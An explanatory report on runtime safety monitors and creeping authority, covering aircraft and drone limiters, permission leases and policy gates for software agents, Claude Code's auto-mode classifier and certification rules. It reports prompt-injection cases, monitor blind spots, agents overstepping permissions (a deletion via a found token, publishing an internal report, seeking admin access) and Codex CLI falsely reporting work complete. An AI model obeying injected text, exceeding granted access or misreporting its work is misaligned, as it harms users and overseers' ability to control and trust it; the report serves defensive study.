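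In September 2024, the researchers completed 14 test scenarios in five flights, and in some the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within every altitude limit and geofence, but performance suffered. The software began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. A more aggressive blend would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control.

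These results are encouraging, but the tests were few and a human was in command. A learned controller might approach the limits far more often, or in combinations that no test pilot would try. The guarantee also depends on a simplified model that represents the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind.

### Tests with learned controllers

*Aero-VPA* (2026) tested a learned drone controller with and without a shield, a monitor that changes unsafe commands. On one mission, an early version of the controller succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts without the shield and 20 with it. In a repeat, it succeeded in 6 without the shield and 19 with it. Over a larger set of 180 shielded missions, the shield intervened nearly seven times per mission on average.

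Here the shield improved both performance and safety, but it intervened seven times per mission. At that rate it was effectively sharing control of the drone rather than serving as a rarely used backup, so its own errors mattered more. The drone still failed in almost half of its attempts, so the shield did not make up for a weak controller.

In other cases, frequent intervention reduces performance. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compared a shield with its own method, which repairs a neural controller's safety certificate, a mathematical guarantee of safe behaviour. The comparison used 12 settings with obstacles and 200 runs in each. The shield intervened between 1.2 and 29 times per run. With the shield, all runs succeeded in ten settings, and 97% and 99% succeeded in the other two. The repair method succeeded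 in every run.

The shielded controllers also earned a lower average reward in all 12 settings, by 0.3% to 13%, and their runs took 1.1 to 6 times as long. The developers of the competing method made this comparison, which does not show how the shield affects reward or run time relative to having no protection. It does suggest that engineers should treat frequent interventions by the shield as a reason to improve the controller.

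A monitor also protects only what its designers include in the safe set. In driving simulations, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduced faults into high-level commands, such as the target lane and speed. Checking only the vehicle's movement was not enough, because a car can keep a safe distance from everything around it and still enter a restricted zone. A small trial with a learned controller (36 runs per method) led to the same conclusion.

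*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research proposal, keeps a Simplex boundary between learned behaviour and the physical system. It points out that a monitor can detect a broken assumption only if the monitor receives the relevant information. For example, a braking monitor that receives no measure of road grip cannot detect that its assumed deceleration of 7 m/s² is wrong.

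### Wrong predictions and hazards with no safe fallback

The light-aircraft study offers some evidence that an inaccurate model can reduce protection. Hook and colleagues found that the software predicted left-turning escapes less accurately than others. The protection rate was 96.61% for climbing left turns and 98.78% for climbing right turns, so climbing left turns failed nearly three times as often. The prediction error is a plausible cause, though the two groups may have involved different terrain.

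Many of the failures happened near stall speed in very mountainous country. An aircraft in those conditions may have no manoeuvre that clears the ground, so even a perfect monitor would have nothing useful to switch to. The backup can also create a new hazard. In the F-16 tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some scenarios, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

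A safe fallback is also hard to find for cars. A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit, as happened to the stopped vehicles that BlueCruise cars struck. Reaching the hard shoulder is safer but requires working steering and perception, which may be what failed. Similarly, some chemical reactions produce heat for hours, so a shutdown that also stops the cooling can make matters worse.

Under the formal rule, the complex controller should not take the system into a situation where no safe fallback exists. In practice this may mean a lower speed, a wider margin or a ban on using the AI in certain conditions. These restrictions make the system less useful, and there will be pressure to relax them.

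### Nuisance interventions and how to tune a limit

People may ignore or disable a safety system that interrupts them too often. Hook and colleagues cite earlier research in which false alarms quickly led pilots to ignore ground-proximity warnings or switch the system off. F-16 pilots can also switch off Auto GCAS. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that the designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding a collision third.

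This order makes sense if the alternative is a system that pilots disable. Suppose a sensitive version prevents 98% of collisions when it is on, but pilots switch it off for a fifth of their flying time. If the danger is spread evenly over all their flying time, that version prevents only about 78% of collisions. A less sensitive version that prevents 95% and always stays on is much safer.

To measure how much interference pilots would tolerate, the designers asked them to fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached their own comfort threshold and rate their anxiety. The time between that threshold and the last possible moment for an automatic recovery was the "nuisance budget". If the software intervened within that period, it could save the aircraft without annoying the pilot. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided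 false alarms. The researchers also warned that pilots who trusted the system too much might fly more aggressively.

Engineers can use evidence to adjust the margins in hard limits, which addresses a common criticism that fixed margins are too cautious. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that a test project in 2010 carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. Engineers later made small changes to the predictions, recovery manoeuvres, altitude buffers and pilot interface, intended to widen the protection and reduce nuisance.

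Reducing false alarms is much easier to demonstrate than preserving protection. In the light-aircraft study, the software ignored hazards inside rectangular zones around runways. On 2,318 flight segments from March 2021, this raised the share with no activation from 40.2% to 66.3%. The zones would also prevent the software from responding to a real emergency inside them, and ordinary flight records contain too few emergencies to measure how much protection is lost.

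Operators therefore often see false interventions but almost never see a missed hazard, so if they adjust a limit using everyday experience alone, they will tend to loosen it. Each loosening gives the complex controller more command authority, which is authority creep if no one assesses the change.

An assessment needs many realistic hazards as well as many hours of ordinary operation. To show with 95% confidence that a new limit misses fewer than 1% of hazards, engineers need about 300 independent test cases without a miss. Twelve successful rescues with no failures would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 22%. Simulation can supply thousands of cases, but it may be built on the same mistaken assumptions as the monitor, so engineers also need physical measurements of braking, sensor errors and delays in poor conditions.

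Before loosening a limit, engineers can run the proposed limit alongside the old one, without letting the proposed one intervene, and compare when each would have acted. They then need to examine every case where only the old limit acted, using sensors that neither limit relied on. They should repeat the comparison when the learned controller changes, because the new controller may approach the limit in situations that the previous one avoided.

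## Limiting and expiring the permissions of software agents

Software agents act through tools and accounts, so limiting their permissions is the nearest equivalent to putting a limiter on an actuator. Security engineers usually start from least privilege, the principle that a component should have only the rights its job needs, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. An engineer can often list those rights in advance for a conventional program, because its steps are fixed, but this is harder for an agent, which chooses its steps as it goes.

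*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent only needs permission to find that email. The tasks on the list are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, which requires three more tools. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection.

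A legitimate request for more access and a malicious one both reach the agent as text that a tool returns. Permissions fixed at the start would either be too narrow for the agent to finish its task or broad enough to allow tasks the user never gave it.

### Three ways to grant the same permissions

Even if an engineer knows which permissions a task needs, there is still the question of when the agent should hold them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, distinguish four sets of permissions at each step:

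- Required: the smallest set the current step needs.
- Granted: what someone has explicitly given the agent.
- Reachable: what the agent could use at that moment, through any active credential or session.
- Exercised: what it actually uses.

An agent can reach more than anyone granted it, as in the PocketOS deletion, where it found a powerful token in an unrelated file.

The table compares three ways of granting permissions to an agent that reads a record, changes a configuration and notifies a colleague. Each step has its own permission. A lease is a permission that expires automatically, in this case at the end of the step.

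| Grant | Reachable at step 1 | Reachable at step 2 | Reachable at step 3 | Excess | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | Read, configure, notify | Read, configure, notify | Read, configure, notify | 6 | 3 |
| Added when needed, never removed | Read | Read, configure | Read, configure, notify | 3 | 3 |
| Lease for each step | Read | Configure | Notify | 0 | 0 |

The excess column counts every reachable permission that the current step does not need, once per step. The stale column counts only those the agent has finished with, so it measures privilege creep. The read permission is stale at step 2, and the read and configure permissions are stale at step 3, for a total of three capability-steps. Waiting to grant permissions halves the excess but does not change the stale count. Under the first two grants, the agent still holds all three permissions after the task ends.

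Yu and colleagues replayed 12 scripted tasks of four to seven steps in storage, communication and cloud computing. The first two grants left an average of 13 stale capability-steps per task, and leases left none. Giving the agent every permission in its field also left 13 stale capability-steps, plus 91 for permissions the task never needed. Narrowing the scope removes only the 91, so permissions must also expire to remove the 13.

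The figure of 13 is a matter of arithmetic. If each of n steps needs its own permission and none expires, the stale total is:

1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

That gives 6, 10, 15 and 21 for tasks of four, five, six and seven steps, which average 13. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a 50-step task of this kind would accumulate 1,225. Real tasks reuse permissions, so they would accumulate fewer.

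No model chose the actions in the fixed replay, so it cannot show how agents behave. It also cannot show that leases are practical. The researchers wrote the tasks and specified what each step needed, but a real system would have to determine those needs itself. None of the tasks branched, retried a step or used a permission twice, which is when a lease is most likely to expire too soon. The replay also does not measure how common stale permissions are in real deployments.

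Yu and colleagues also ran a small live test of Qwen2 7B on a simulated email task. After the model sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another message to an outsider. It tried to do so in all 12 attacked runs. It succeeded in all nine runs where its permissions lasted and in none of the three runs with leases, and it completed the real task every time. The test covered only one task, one model and one attack. The leases also covered types of action but not their details, so an attack that arrived while the agent still had permission to send might have worked.

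### Earned authority under a fixed ceiling

Leases handle the steps of a single task, but an agent that works for months changes as it saves memories, gains tools and passes work to other agents. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ask when permission given to an agent should still apply after it has changed.

In their proposal, a user's grant fixes three things: the agent's initial authority, a permission ceiling and a list of changes that the grant can survive. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink at any time but can grow only if specified evidence supports it, such as a record of passed tests. The system then applies one rule:

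active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means the agent gets only the permissions that appear in both sets. Only the user can raise the upper limit on its permissions, by issuing a new grant.

Suppose a user lets a coding agent edit files and run tests, with a ceiling that also includes publishing to a test server. Good results might earn the agent permission to publish there. If it then proposes publishing to the live site, the rule removes that permission and the agent carries on with the rest. But if the supplier replaces the underlying model and the user's list does not allow for that, the system suspends the whole grant before the next protected action, even if that action is only a file edit, because the user approved a different agent.

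Zhang and Zhang describe six kinds of change that a monitor should look for:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Control of the agent | New model, instructions or saved memory |
| Capability | New tool or credential |
| Delegation | Another agent takes over part of the work |
| Task phase | Work moves from testing to deployment |
| Trust | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction |
| Enforcement | A weaker approval rule or less logging |

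A change of phase is easy to miss because the agent's model, memory and tools may stay the same. A monitor that compared only lists of tools would not detect an agent's move from testing code to publishing it, even though the agent's next mistake could then affect everyone who uses the software.

The weakness of earned authority is that the agent may produce the evidence itself. If passing tests earns it more access, a manipulated agent could run easy tests until it reached the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang accept this and conclude that such evidence can make ordinary mistakes less harmful but provides no security below the ceiling. A tighter guarantee needs something the agent cannot produce, such as an outside audit or a person's signature. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, similarly warns that an update's success is evidence that it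 is useful, not permission to use it more widely.

Evidence also accumulates, so an agent's authority would tend to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing permissions that the agent has not used for a set number of steps.

They have not tested the proposal on any agent. They offer a mathematical proof, which depends on three main conditions: every protected action must pass through a monitor, the agent must be unable to alter that monitor, and the monitor must never underestimate what an action will do. Then:

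actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The last condition is the hardest to meet. In one constructed example, an agent's software adds a network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs a permitted test that sends its output to a remote server, and it can repeat this any number of times.

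The proof also covers each effect separately, so it does not rule out semantic privilege escalation, such as reading a secret and then sending it in a message. The proposal offers little protection against habitual approval, because a user who clicks through every request for a new grant can raise the ceiling without thinking. Zhang and Zhang suggest measuring how often actions escape an old grant after a change, how often the system suspends a grant needlessly, and how often users have to authorise the agent again. The last two would largely determine whether users tolerate the system.

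### Enforcing a policy outside the model

A ceiling on an agent's permissions works only if something other than the agent enforces it. Many teams put a file of rules in their code repository and treat it as a control. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word file of this kind alongside a gate, a filter outside the model that blocked forbidden requests. Agents tried to cross a boundary in five of the 90 steps run behind the gate. Three of those steps were without the rules file and two were with it. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests.

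The study provides less evidence about the rules file. Because of a scripting error, the runs with the file and those without it always had the gate at three of the four boundaries, so nobody knows what those agents would have done without the gate. The file may have had some effect. In all five runs without the file, one agent used an access token it had found, but the token never reached the service in the five runs with the file.

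Progent, built by Shi and colleagues, is a more flexible gate. Its policies are explicit rules about tools and the details of each call, such as "allow Slack messages only to Alice". It blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether each change would allow anything new. Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow the policy, but changes that widen it need approval. In tests, only 6% of changes widened the policy, so a person would have few to review.

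Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many of their real tasks as before.

In those tests, Progent automatically accepted every proposed widening of permissions, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore came from the content of the policies, not the approval step. When a person reviewed the policies and each widening, no attacks succeeded.

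An attack can also fail because the agent ignores it, which leaves the gate untested. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing five defences on calls that the agent had not made. The paper built 10,471 test calls from AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and weighted each unnecessary call by the harm it could do, from 1 for reading the wrong file to 27 for an irreversible payment.

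Progent allowed 10.3% of the weighted total when the researchers counted each call once, at the earliest point it could arise. It allowed 3.4% when they repeated the calls throughout each task, because Progent's policy narrows during the task. In one task, the agent had to raise a rent payment to 1,200, but Progent would also have let it set the payment to 0.01.

Progent had little effect on how many tasks agents completed. Agents finished 87.6% of tasks both with and without Progent when a stronger model wrote the policies, and 5.2 percentage points fewer with Progent when a weaker model did. Progent enforces policies exactly, but each policy is a model's estimate of what the task needs. Repeated runs on identical input gave the same verdict on only 92.5% to 95.3% of calls.

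### How Claude Code's classifier decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language-model classifier judges actions one at a time, without a written policy for each task. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, recent versions start in this mode by default in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

Claude Code automatically allows tools that only read or search, and actions covered by a user's narrow allow-rules. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because version control lets the user review them. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere.

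Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's explanations and the results its tools return. This keeps the agent's arguments and hostile text on web pages from reaching the classifier. However, the classifier also lacks some of the facts. For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. A separate scan checks tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

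The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same information again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test actions | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
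| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The classifier's second stage removes most false alarms but lets more overeager actions through. If 20 of 10,000 actions were overeager, the classifier would block about 17 of them and miss about three, and it would also block about 40 harmless actions.

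The 17% is uncertain because it corresponds to only about nine misses in 52, which is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to overwriting the shared history.

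When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

Later figures, including the 89% of planted commands that the classifier blocked in the tester experiment, are mostly better. In a pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic reduced the share of synthetic attacks that the classifier missed from 12% to 7%. In another company's test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks switched off, so the models' own resistance explains almost all of that result. None of these tests updates the 17%, because they used planted commands or deliberate attacks, not cases where an agent overstepped on its own initiative.

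Outside tests have been less favourable. Sharma and colleagues found that auto mode allowed 30% of the harm-weighted unnecessary calls, not much better than the 36% for a simple list of permitted tools. But their tasks were mostly office work and banking, and Anthropic built the classifier for coding. Auto mode did block the rent payment of 0.01 that Progent allowed, and it reduced task completion by only 3.4 percentage points.

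BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 prompts about routine server and code maintenance, many of them vague about what the agent could touch. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the request (81%). It missed 70% of those that reached its classifier, which implies that 51 of the 115 never reached it, so a better classifier would not have stopped them. The rates are weak evidence about everyday use because the account is second-hand, the test was built around ambiguity, and another Claude model did much of the grading. The test still suggests that the rules deciding which actions skip the classifier need as much testing as the classifier itself.

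### Whether an AI should perform the approval check

Approving a risky command is a safety function, and in auto mode a classifier model now performs it. Anthropic tested the classifier before making it the default, so this extension of authority was planned, at least for the kinds of action Anthropic tested.

The best argument for the change is that the human check worked badly in the planted-command experiment. The classifier has also stopped serious mistakes in real work. Anthropic describes one agent that tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed. Another was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control.

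One objection to the classifier is that it may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. At launch, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agents. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier protects against persuasion, but two similar models could still misread a request in the same way. The published error rates show how often the classifier fails, but not whether it fails on the requests the agent is most likely to misunderstand.

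The classifier also changes. Anthropic hardened it after the Apollo pilot. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This was an improvement overall, but it means the approval check is now subject to negative flips.

Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Someone who sees few prompts may also be poorly prepared to take over after the third block, though nobody seems to have measured this.

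This evidence suggests that the classifier is a better check than users routinely clicking to approve actions, but a poor substitute for removing a permission. If an agent has only a read-only credential for a live database, it cannot delete the data even if the classifier wrongly approves the deletion. Anthropic has added "hard denies" for actions the classifier should block even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets to an outside service. These are closer to a fixed limit, but a model still has to recognise that an action falls into a denied category.

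### What tighter permissions cost

People have to define what these systems treat as normal. Anthropic explains that the classifier initially trusts only the working folder and the online code repositories already configured for the project. For example, it blocks an agent from writing to a team's cloud storage until someone adds that storage to the settings. A sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer, gives firmer protection but must be reconfigured for each new capability.

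Tighter permissions can also break tasks. Suppose a task needs 20 calls and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly refused. All 20 would go through about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), so about a third of such tasks would fail unless the agent found another way.

In tests by Sharma and colleagues, AC4A, in which a model writes the policy once at the start of each task, reduced completion from 85.6% to 50.5% with one policy-writing model and to 39.2% with another. With the first model, it still allowed 11% of the harm-weighted unnecessary calls, about the same as Progent, so the lost work brought no extra security. This result counts against AC4A but is encouraging for the general approach, because it means that a strict policy need not be disruptive.

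Written rules can also make an agent perform worse. One agent in Dhuri's study, Codex CLI, passed 99.0% of hidden tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it. The file required agents to do exactly what the task specified, but also to add a safeguard against duplicate requests, which these tasks had not specified. Codex CLI added the safeguard. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the work complete although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points with the same file.

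People who lose time to refusals look for ways around them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Auto mode ignores any allow-rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, since such a rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. But the rule stays in the user's settings and takes effect again when the user switches to another mode.

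## Certification and the rules that trigger a new assessment

When engineers loosen a limit or widen a permission, the original assessment may no longer describe the system. The condition under which a standard or law requires a new assessment is called the change trigger. The table shows whether each of nine sets of rules would have required one when a component's authority grew by integration, by update or by habit.

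| Rules | Where they apply | Integration | Update | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Electronic safety systems; 61511 covers process plants | Yes, if it changes the safety system or what the plant needs from it | Same | Partly, through periodic assessments |
| US process-safety rule | Plants with highly hazardous chemicals | Yes | Yes, except "replacement in kind" | Only at a five-yearly review |
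| ISO 26262 | Electronics in road vehicles | Yes | Yes | No |
| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle software updates | Only if an update makes the connection | Yes, if it affects an approved system | No |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driving aids that both steer and control speed | Yes, if it changes the approved aid | Same | Partly, through monitoring and reports |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance or the intended purpose | Same | No |
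| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery, from January 2027 | Only if the new risk calls for certain protective measures | Same | No |
| US medical-device rules | Devices on the US market | Yes, if the manufacturer makes a significant change | Yes, unless an agreed plan covers it | No |
| Aircraft certification | Aircraft designs | Yes | Yes, in more depth for "major" changes | No |

A "yes" means someone must at least analyse the change. A full reassessment usually follows only if that analysis finds an effect on safety, and the company making the change often does the analysis itself.

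### Process plants

The first edition of IEC 61511, the process-industry counterpart of IEC 61508, required engineers to analyse the effect of any modification to a safety system (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2003). If the modification affected safety, they had to return to the earliest phase of the system's life cycle that it affected, which could mean repeating the hazard analysis.

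An AI optimiser is usually separate from the safety system. For changes to the ordinary control system, the process or the operating conditions, the 2003 edition had only a note that engineers "should" review whether they would place different or more frequent demands on the safety system. In such standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. A plant could therefore have added the optimiser from the earlier risk calculation without breaking a binding rule on modifications, even though it caused five times as many disturbances.

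The second edition, from 2016, is stricter. IEC (2020) explains that plants tend to change systems piece by piece, so the committee clarified how to manage such changes, including those that affect the requirements on an existing safety system. A higher demand rate is one such change. If an optimiser raised the demands on a shutdown system from 0.4 to 2 a year, the system would have to become five times as reliable to restore the original risk. The demand rate would also pass one a year, above which the standard measures reliability in dangerous failures per hour, according to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*.

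The rules on independence offer some protection before any change takes place. Under the 2003 edition, engineers who combined safety and non-safety functions in a safety system's application software had to treat all of it as belonging to the highest integrity level present, unless they could show that the functions were independent. This gave them a strong incentive to keep a neural network off the shutdown computer. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* adds that a plant can now claim at most two protection layers, and a total risk reduction factor of 100, for its ordinary control system. Engineers must also check for common causes of failure when they count several instrumented safeguards against one hazard.

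Authority gained through habit is harder to catch, but periodic assessment gives these standards an advantage over most others. The 61508 Association's *FSA Guidance Document* (2019) describes five stages of assessment. In stage 4, which covers a system in operation, the assessor reviews alarm analyses, incident reports and logs of bypassed safeguards, and checks that the plant has kept its hazard assessment up to date. Stage 5 covers modifications and must start before work begins on site.

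A good assessor might notice from these records that operators had stopped investigating alarms the AI ranked low. But Stage 4 mainly concerns the condition and management of the safety system. The association's list includes no measure of how often operators accept wrong advice, so a plant could pass while the AI's effective authority was rising.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats IEC 61511 as relevant good practice when it judges whether a company has complied with the law, according to its *Guidance for retrospective application*. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes a US federal rule that requires plants to manage changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, except for "replacements in kind".

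That exception works well for a valve, because the rule defines a replacement in kind as one that satisfies the design specification, and an identical valve clearly does. A retrained model is harder to classify because it may meet every written requirement and still behave differently in cases the specification doesn't cover. A plant that treated the new model as a replacement in kind would skip a review that might find a negative flip.

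### How TR 5469 classifies AI

IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It is guidance and contains no change trigger. Its main contribution is a way to classify AI by how it is used and by how well engineers can check it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the final draft, sets out six usage levels:

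| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions automatically, as with some diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only to develop the system, where the resulting function can decide automatically |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system, with no automatic decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
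| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of separation and control of the AI's behaviour |

A separate scale sorts technology into three classes by how far engineers can develop and review it using existing safety standards. They can do so for Class I, only partly for Class II, and not for Class III.

Level C comes closest to describing authority creep. ISO/IEC gives the example of AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, as the plant optimiser does. An engineer who applied the scheme honestly would therefore have to consider the shutdown system, even though the optimiser never sends it a command.

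The boundary between levels C and D is easy to get wrong. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to a program that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. Operators would use the forecast to act before the gas reached a flammable concentration and triggered an emergency shutdown. The paper places the program at level D because a conventional computer controls the shutdown independently.

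Level C seems a better fit. The program is meant to help operators avoid shutdowns, so it will lower the demand rate if it works. It can also use the same sensor readings as the shutdown system, and a falsely reassuring forecast might lead operators to wait. The automatic shutdown would still act, so the physical protection remains strong. But Flehmig and colleagues count only the automatic shutdown as the safety function, and the operators' earlier response may be a protection layer too. Engineers have little reason to study that response if the program is labelled "no effect".

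Ladkin objects that TR 5469's picture of a model and an ordinary algorithm does not fit NASA's adaptive aircraft, and this also affects assessment. TR 5469 treats the algorithm as having no safety role of its own and suggests that engineers can often check it by existing methods. But a controller that sends the wrong commands can cause harm, and Ladkin concludes that the report does not adequately address such controllers.

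The distinction matters when a component moves from advice to control. TR 5469 describes a model that answers questions and something else that acts on the answers. A system that began that way may no longer fit that description once an engineer lets the model move a valve. The usage levels partly cover this case, since an AI that makes automatic decisions inside a safety system is A1 whatever its internal structure. Ladkin suggests assessing instead whether a model is accurate on the questions it will receive and whether people can trace its reasoning. New integrations change those questions, so his approach would at least give engineers a reason to reassess the model.

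He also points out that courts may treat guidance as evidence of good practice, even though following it is voluntary. ISO and IEC are working on a successor, TS 22440, whose first part will contain requirements rather than guidance, for use alongside existing standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Flehmig and colleagues still listed it as a committee draft in October 2026.

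The delay affects IEC 61508 itself. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on a third edition, which will replace the 2010 edition. In the British Standards Institution's (BSI) draft of the same title, the standard covers Class I software by itself and Class II software only in combination with TS 22440, and it does not cover Class III software. Unless the committee finishes TS 22440 soon, engineers will have a new general standard that relies on missing requirements for much of the AI they want to use.

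The new edition adds little about operators' habits. Its human-factors requirements apply only to the hazard and risk analysis, and BSI's draft says that the human side of design is "not considered in detail". An analyst may therefore have to predict at the outset how operators will behave, with no specific duty to check the prediction later.

### Road vehicles and aircraft

ISO 26262 grades hazards in cars from A to D, with D the strictest. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that each safety goal gets its grade from its hazard, and the detailed requirements get theirs from the safety goal. The grade determines how strongly the standard recommends particular development methods.

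Engineers grade a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how likely the driver is to avoid the harm. For a potentially fatal hazard in everyday driving, the grade is B if at least 99% of drivers could avoid it, C if at least 90% could, and D if fewer could. Suppose 99.5% of drivers would take over in time when a steering aid is new, but only 95% would after a year of relying on it. The hazard should then move from B to C, even though the car has not changed.

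ISO 26262 requires engineers to analyse the effects of changing a design or using an existing part in a new environment, which covers updates and most integrations. Manufacturers must also monitor their cars in the field, but no rule requires them to recalculate the grade when drivers' attention falls by a set amount. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance on the evidence engineers need to argue that a car with AI is safe, but it doesn't give regulators a new power to demand a safety case.

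UN Regulation 156 has a more direct trigger. It applies in the EU, Japan and other places that have adopted it, but not in the United States. Before releasing a software update, a manufacturer must identify which other systems depend on the updated one. It must also record whether the update adds or alters functions, affects a system that regulators have approved, or affects anything else the car needs to operate safely. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority.

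This is unusually close to a rule about adjacent functions. A manufacturer that retrained a camera model would have to ask whether emergency braking used the model's output. Tesla's rolling-stop feature would probably have needed approval before release. In the United States, the regulator negotiated its removal about 15 months after release. The weakness is that the manufacturer makes the first judgement. Authorities check its update process and renew its certificate at least every three years, but they do not test every update.

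Regulation 156 would not have covered Uber's takeover of the Volvo's brakes, because Uber modified the car after Volvo built it. US law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that meets a federal safety standard, but in 2018 no such standard required automatic emergency braking.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver aids that both steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and respond if not. Manufacturers must also monitor how the aid performs in use and report to the authorities at least once a year. These reports could help regulators notice growing reliance on the aid, which the NTSB blamed in part for the BlueCruise crashes, if they contain the right data. Data on how quickly drivers take over could reveal the problem earlier than crash counts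 would.

Under aircraft rules, manufacturers classify each design change as major or minor according to its effect on the aircraft's characteristics, and a major change receives closer review. The missed MCAS reassessment showed that this trigger can fail when the classification is based on poor information.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 guidance on machine learning sets levels of AI partly by how much authority the human user keeps, which makes a planned move from advice to control easy to see. The guidance does not cover systems that continue to learn in operation, so each retrained model should go through the usual process for design changes. But the levels describe the authority that designers intended to leave with the pilot, so a pilot who follows nearly every recommendation is still classed as having full authority.

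### The EU's two kinds of substantial modification

The AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. The second criterion could cover many adjacent components. For critical infrastructure, however, the law's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to run, such as water-pressure monitoring. A program that optimises the pumps and thereby triggers the pressure alarm more often may fall outside that description.

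The EU AI Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft under their own laws. The systems it does cover need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A conformity assessment checks that a product meets the legal requirements. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

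The trigger covers updates well and integrations fairly well, but it covers changes in how staff use the system badly. The provider defines the intended purpose in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, so that purpose stays the same even if staff begin to use the system for something else. The Act requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse and to design the system so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the system must follow the instructions and monitor its operation. These duties are useful, but none of them requires a new assessment when staff come to rely on the system more.

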